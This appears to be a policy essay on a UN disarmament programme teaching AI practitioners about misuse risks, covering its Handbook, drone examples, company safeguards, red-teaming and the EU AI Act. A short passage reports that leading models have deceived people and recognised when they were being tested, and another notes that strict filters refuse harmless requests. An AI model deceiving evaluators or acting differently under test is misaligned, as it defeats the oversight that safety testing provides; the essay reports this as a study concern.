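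All these groups met in May 2025 in New York, where SIPRI organised a panel with UNODA and two research centres at New York University on how to prepare AI practitioners to deal with the risks. The guests also toured a robotics laboratory. Over the next two days, researchers, teachers and students compared ways of covering dual-use risks in technical courses, then met officials at UN headquarters, including the UN's technology envoy and the chair of the General Assembly's disarmament committee. A speaker's page about the meetings, *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, also describes a talk for people with no technical background on how language models work and why they make things up. That seems useful, since diplomats who don't understand the technology are poorly placed to ask developers for safeguards.

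The planners also wanted about ten podcasts and nine or ten blog posts, on subjects such as export controls, careful publication and knowing one's customers. They intended to publish both on UNODA's project site.

### The Handbook

In July 2025 UNODA published the programme's teaching text, the *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Ovink and Palayer, 2025). It is meant to give AI practitioners the basic knowledge they need to understand, evaluate and reduce the risk that someone will misuse their work. It is for teachers who want course material and for people reading on their own. The Handbook concentrates on misuse, as the funding decision required, whereas the SIPRI report that followed in November also covers accidents and structural risks.

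As planned in 2022, the Handbook would first explain how decisions about developing and sharing research can raise or lower the risk of misuse. Then it would introduce the relevant international law, export controls and military safety concerns. Finally, it would offer practical tools, such as risk-assessment templates and methods for judging a technology's impact.

Suppose a research group has written software that finds and follows people in drone footage, to help mountain rescue teams. To understand, evaluate and reduce the risk of misuse, the group could start by listing who else might want to follow people from the air. Secret police might want to watch a demonstration, and an armed group might want to guide an explosive drone.

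Next, the researchers estimate how likely each misuse is, how bad it would be, and how much their software would add to what these people already have. The armed group can already buy a drone that follows a moving person, so it gains little. The secret police may gain more, if the software can keep track of hundreds of people at once. The researchers may therefore be able to do more about the less deadly misuse.

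Then they choose safeguards. They could train the software on lone, motionless people in open country and leave crowds out of the data. That would make it worse at watching demonstrations but barely affect its usefulness to rescuers. They could also publish their paper but give the trained model only to rescue services, after checking whether export rules apply. This has greater drawbacks, because other scientists can't fully check the results and a volunteer team in a poor country may wait months for access. The researchers have to decide before they release anything, since they can't recall a model once strangers have copied it.

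Both safeguards would make misuse slower or more expensive for someone who had hoped to get the software free, but they would not stop a government with its own engineers. Many assessments of this kind can achieve no more than that delay or added expense.

### Did the programme change anything?

The first three workshops trained 60 students. If the other two were about as large, the programme trained about a hundred in total, fewer than a big university can have in one machine-learning lecture. The planners knew they could not teach the world's AI students themselves and were counting on teachers to copy the activities, so the best measure of success is how many teachers have done so.

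There is little public sign so far that the programme has led professors to change their courses or companies to change their products. In July 2025, Ovink and Palayer spoke to more than 200 people at the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva. UNODA promoted the Handbook to AI practitioners that autumn, when Ovink spoke at a robotics conference in Seoul, in a session hosted by Google DeepMind and Seoul National University, and visited researchers at Princeton. These events show only that people heard about the programme's message. UNODA's publication page offers the Handbook only in English, although the planners had warned that language could limit its use in the Global South.

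Umeå University and New York University worked closely with the programme. This is weak evidence that it won over new institutions, because Ovink had already run projects on responsible innovation with both universities, and three of the six board members worked at one or the other.

The planners intended to survey participants before and after the activities to show the activities' short-term and long-term value. UNODA and SIPRI also had to send the EU quarterly joint reports, on which the Council would base its evaluation. Neither the survey results nor an evaluation seems to be public, so outsiders cannot check how much the students learned. In November 2025 Boulanin and colleagues still described universities' efforts to bring responsible AI into their teaching as limited, though it would be unfair to blame a programme of this size for that.

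Even excellent survey results would be hard to interpret. The organisers chose students partly for their motivation, and someone who volunteers for two days on AI and peace is likely to be receptive. Students who take a compulsory course and would rather be coding are harder to persuade. A survey taken as people leave also measures what they know and intend, not what they do when a safeguard would delay a paper or lose a customer.

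A better test would not cost much. A few universities could teach the five units to half the students in an ordinary AI course, chosen at random, and then give the whole class the same project to assess. Examiners who didn't know which students had taken the units could count the realistic misuses and workable safeguards each student found. A year later, the universities could check whether the two halves differed in what they had published or held back.

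## Why involve industry and universities, and is that enough?

Teaching developers to spot misuse is worthwhile only if they can do something about it that governments can't. Nakamitsu thinks developers can, but she has explained why only in passing, usually when talking about weapons.

### What Nakamitsu wants from companies and scientists

Nakamitsu's clearest argument for involving industry and universities is that governments need their expertise. In the December 2018 interview, the journal mentioned the Google employees who had protested that year against their company's work for the Pentagon, and asked how far technology companies took part in talks on AI weapons. She replied that firms large and small had contributed to the treaty talks on autonomous weapons. She called academic and private-sector expertise "crucial" because governments need up-to-date technical information and should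 hear from people who had not traditionally taken part in arms control. UNODA also lists a May 2026 video message from her to a workshop on policy and diplomacy for scientists.

She also called this engagement "a two-way street". Companies and scientists inform the diplomats, and in return the UN asks them to innovate responsibly and take care over how they spread scientific knowledge. Their expertise is a reason to consult them, but it takes a further argument to show that they have these responsibilities.

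A further argument is that developers can prevent harm early, while they are still designing the product. Nakamitsu came closest to making it in her October 2025 speech, when she praised "responsibility by design", the practice of building ethics and legal compliance into every stage of an AI system's life, and said diplomats should give the idea more attention. But she was talking about military AI, where an army can write its requirements into a contract. UNODA applies the argument to civilian AI and to students, who will soon be making the design decisions.

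Nakamitsu's calls for outside involvement would let companies advise but leave decisions to governments. In 2018 she described autonomous weapons as a subject for "State consideration", with outsiders contributing. In a June 2026 video message to the UN's first informal exchanges on military AI, she asked how to ensure a genuinely inclusive process for all stakeholders, as Italy's disarmament delegation reported in *Informal exchanges in Geneva on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026). Her office, UNODA, asked in its agenda for the meeting, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), how to allow outside input "while preserving State-led decision making".

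Some of her UN colleagues want developers more closely involved. Gosia Loy, co-deputy head of UNIDIR, called it "absolutely indispensable" for the technology community to help design AI safety frameworks from the outset (Maigné, 2025, *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'*). Governments could accept that and still keep the final vote, but developers who help draft the rules would have a good deal of influence over the final version.

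### How companies test and restrict their products

Most of the evidence on whether developers can reduce misuse early comes from the largest AI companies. Boulanin and colleagues describe two methods these companies use to find out what a model could do if someone misused it.

A benchmark is a standard exam for AI models. Specialists write questions with known answers, for example on biology that a weapon-maker would need, and the company scores the model's replies. Another AI can do the scoring, so the company can repeat the exam cheaply and compare one model with the next. But a model may score well only because its training data included the answers. The exam is also a poor measure of how deep the model's knowledge goes.

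Red-teaming is closer to what the programme's students practised. Experts try to get the model to help with an attack, or to trick it past its safeguards. The company fixes the flaws they find, and they try again. This takes a lot of time, and the results depend on who does the testing. When OpenAI hired experts to test GPT-4, it found that their creativity, motivation and skill varied.

Both methods also assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which has become less safe to assume. According to the United Nations, Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of its scientific panel on AI, said in July 2026 that leading models had proved capable of deceiving people and of recognising when they were being tested.

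Once a company knows what to worry about, it can build in safeguards. It can remove dangerous material from the training data and add a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. A drone maker can program its aircraft to stay out of protected areas. After release, the company can ask users for identification, sell only to approved customers, limit the number of requests, and monitor use for abuse. If it finds any, it can revoke the customer's licence or withhold software updates.

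Boston Dynamics, which makes four-legged robots, has developed ways to detect when someone has armed one of them or fired a weapon from it, and even when a robot is near gunfire. This improves on DJI's public opposition to armed drones because it gives Boston Dynamics a chance of finding out about a particular misuse. But detection doesn't stop the first shot, and a robot near gunfire may be helping the police to look inside a building. Someone still has to judge what is happening and have a way to intervene. Withholding updates, for example, might not matter to an army that keeps its robots offline.

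### The limits of company safeguards in 2025

Boston Dynamics, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Anthropic told Boulanin and colleagues that such measures had let them detect or quickly stop many forms of misuse, but admitted that they could not foresee every form. Before releasing two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI had concentrated on the risks of malware and misleading political content. It was surprised when users generated spam for a dubious medical product and role-played racist fantasies.

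A company can respond by tightening its filters, but stricter filters block more harmless requests. A nurse who asks how much of a drug is fatal may get the same refusal as a poisoner. Filters can also slow the product down, which gives the company a commercial reason to loosen them.

Outsiders can't easily check how well the safeguards work. Boulanin and colleagues found few technical details in companies' published safety frameworks about, for instance, how a company tests whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. Company representatives replied that such details could help an attacker get around the safeguards. That is a good reason to keep the exact test questions secret, but not to withhold who did the testing, how long they had, or what result would have stopped the release. Many companies' terms of use also deter independent researchers from attacking the models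 to look for weaknesses, or make such testing practically impossible.

Small firms make up most of Europe's AI industry, and they typically have few or no staff to look for misuse. The ones Boulanin and colleagues consulted asked for checklists, self-assessments and simple ways to screen customers. A checklist would help a firm that had never thought to ask who was buying its software, but it would be less useful to five engineers trying to work out whether their route-planning program lets a militia do anything it couldn't already do.

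### Should a researcher publish a drone-swarm algorithm?

University researchers often produce theory that nobody could misuse directly. Doctoral students at the programme's workshops said it took a lot of imagination to see how their work might do harm. Applied research is easier to judge. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of a new algorithm for controlling a drone swarm.

Suppose a doctoral student has written software that lets thirty drones map a forest fire without a pilot for each. She wants to post the code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, where armies and armed groups could also download it.

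She could start with her university's review board, if it has one. The board might tell her whether export controls apply and who else would want the code. But such boards typically wait for researchers to come to them. Boulanin and colleagues heard that scholars, especially junior ones, often publish without asking, sometimes even when required to ask.

Say the board notices that the student's swarm keeps flying when it loses radio contact. This is useful in a smoky valley, and also on a battlefield where the enemy jams radio signals. She could publish the mathematics and the fire-mapping results but leave out the code for flying without radio contact. The scientists who used a drug-discovery model to design toxic molecules similarly presented the general logic of their experiment without the full details. Their readers still learned that the method worked, which may be the most useful thing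 for an imitator to know. The student could show the journal's reviewers the full code in confidence so that they can still check her results, and ask them about misuse at the same time.

She could also release a version with reduced functions, for example one that controls only five drones. This works only if she removes whatever makes larger swarms possible. If the limit is just a number in the code, anyone can change it.

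Other fire researchers may need the full version. Before sharing it, she could check who they are, who funds their work and whether they would pass the code on. These checks take time, and a careless university could end up suspecting everyone from certain countries.

The sensible choice is probably to publish the method and the smaller version and share the rest with partners she trusts. As with the mountain rescue software, this would only delay misuse, and would achieve little if another laboratory posted an equivalent program a month later.

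The student also has her career to think about. Universities hire and promote people for what they publish and give no credit for time spent assessing misuse. If she waits for the board while a rival publishes, the rival gets the recognition. A delay does less harm to a tenured professor's career, so Boulanin and colleagues ask senior academics to set an example. They also suggest awarding prizes for responsible work and considering it in promotions. These reforms would cost little and are worth trying, but promotion committees will always find it easier to count papers than to measure how much harm someone prevented.

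### Competition and voluntary promises

Companies have the same problem, with more money at stake. Boulanin and colleagues call responsible innovation a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if everyone took care, but each company gains by taking less care than its rivals.

Imagine two companies that are about to release similar chatbots. Each can spend three months on safety tests or skip them. These are invented profits for one of the companies:

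| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 10 | 4 |
| **Company skips tests** | 14 | 7 |

The company earns more by skipping the tests whether the rival tests (14 instead of 10) or not (7 instead of 4). The rival reasons the same way, so both skip the tests and earn 7, when both could have tested and earned 10. Training the staff in responsible innovation doesn't change these numbers. A guaranteed fine of more than 4 for skipping the tests would make testing more profitable whatever the rival does.

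The example assumes that customers don't care about safety. Nakamitsu's 2023 argument that good regulation speeds up adoption implies that they do, which would make the temptation smaller. But customers can reward careful companies only if they can identify them, which requires common standards and honest reporting.

The industry's recent history fits the pessimistic version fairly well. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google and Anthropic reportedly hurried out their own products. Many safety staff later left OpenAI because they thought the company wasn't careful enough. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and many did, but the promise itself included no penalty for weakening a framework later.

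Voluntary promises may still be worth having. Speakers at a seminar described in the Japan Institute of International Affairs' *Emerging Technology in International Peace and Security* observed that non-binding rules can become binding in practice if they attract strong political support. Such rules can also lose that support quickly, as happened soon after the programme's panel at the UN in October 2024.

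Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. He told the panel that companies were ready to act responsibly, and cited their cooperation with the US government as a sign that they accepted the need for regulatory limits. According to UNODA, Kerstin Vignard of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory disputed the idea that innovation is inherently fragile or beneficial, and wanted robust regulatory standards to guide it. Three months after the panel, a new US administration took office and revoked the executive order that had encouraged companies to work with the government on preventing misuse.

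Vignard's point also bears on Nakamitsu's assurance that the UN does not want to hamper innovation. If innovation is more resilient than its defenders suggest, governments can ask more of companies without doing it much harm. Of the other two panellists, Julia Stoyanovich of New York University wanted developers and policymakers to share responsibility for AI education, while Boulanin pointed to new laws in the EU and California. All the panellists agreed that AI needs regulatory oversight, so they differed mainly over how far to rely on companies' goodwill, and events in 2025 supported Vignard's position.

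One risk of regulation is that companies will shape the rules in their favour. Governments involve companies because they know the technology best, but officials with less expertise then struggle to tell technical objections from commercial ones. During the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, companies lobbied against a legal duty to evaluate whether their models could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The largest companies also prefer light national rules to a UN-led system, which they doubt could respond quickly enough. They may be right about the UN, but they also benefit from lighter rules.

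Governments' best response is to employ their own experts. Countries including Britain, the United States, Japan and South Korea announced national institutes to work on AI safety and security. Many other states can't afford one. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that the UN's telecommunication agency help them pool staff and share test results.

### When states disagree about misuse

Even a conscientious company needs to know which uses to prevent, and governments disagree about that. Ukraine has relied heavily on modified commercial technology to defend itself against Russia, and several European countries have since become less worried about military use of civilian products. Germany began to reconsider the "civil clause" that had kept some of its universities out of military research. The European Commission proposed opening its next research programme, due to start in 2028, to dual-use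 projects. The student with the drone swarm might therefore find that her funder welcomes the same military uses that her ethics board objects to.

A company can also disagree with its own government. In early 2026, Anthropic said that its contracts with the US Department of Defense should exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sakana AI, a Japanese company setting out its own defence policy, describes both uses as still in dispute between the US government and AI companies, including in the courts. Nakamitsu has said that decisions about weapons belong to states, which makes it odd for a company to overrule its own government. But she has also said that developers are responsible for harm they can foresee, so it is odd to expect them to go along with the government. A company can't work out from these claims what to do when they conflict.

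States are unlikely to settle the matter soon. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States stayed away from the June 2026 exchanges on military AI and that Russia opposed any binding measures. The participants agreed on little except that they should keep talking. Enforcement would also be difficult. Maigné reported that David Sully, who runs an AI testing company and used to work for the body that monitors nuclear tests, said at a UNIDIR conference that AI-guided weapons don't leave the forensic signatures that nuclear weapons do.

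Despite their other disagreements, almost all states have joined the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, so a company doesn't have to wait for a new consensus before it stops a chatbot from helping to make nerve gas. The case for involving developers is strongest for these weapons and much weaker for drones, which most armies want.

### Binding rules by December 2026

Boulanin and colleagues conclude that self-governance is not enough and that governments should coordinate minimum standards internationally. The European Union has gone furthest. The report wrongly describes the EU's requirements on general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, as voluntary and free of financial penalties. That is true only of the code of practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

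The Act itself is binding. Article 55 requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. A company that rejects the code must show that it complies in another adequate way. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties applied from August 2025, and from August 2026 the European Commission could fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine that large could change the calculation in the chatbot example if companies expect the Commission to impose it.

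The Act leaves large gaps from a disarmament point of view. It doesn't cover systems built exclusively for military purposes or models developed solely for scientific research. The duties on systemic risk are aimed at models trained with enormous computing power, which few small firms or universities can afford. The drone-swarm student would probably have no duties under the Act.

The UN has no comparable powers. The scientific panel behind the June 2026 warning also found that AI was outpacing governments' ability to adapt. At the Global Dialogue the following month, Guterres said that countries should agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, because a patchwork of incompatible rules "protects no one". The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. These meetings can help governments agree on common tests but can't force companies to take them.

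Outside testing could fill part of that gap. Boulanin and colleagues want companies to let vetted independent testers work with their models without the safety restrictions that ordinary users face. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly supported the creation of national AI safety institutes, which could do some of this work. But companies generally prefer voluntary pledges because these are more flexible, while many academics and civil society groups want enforceable rules. If companies choose and pay the outside testers, they will also have an incentive to pick lenient ones.
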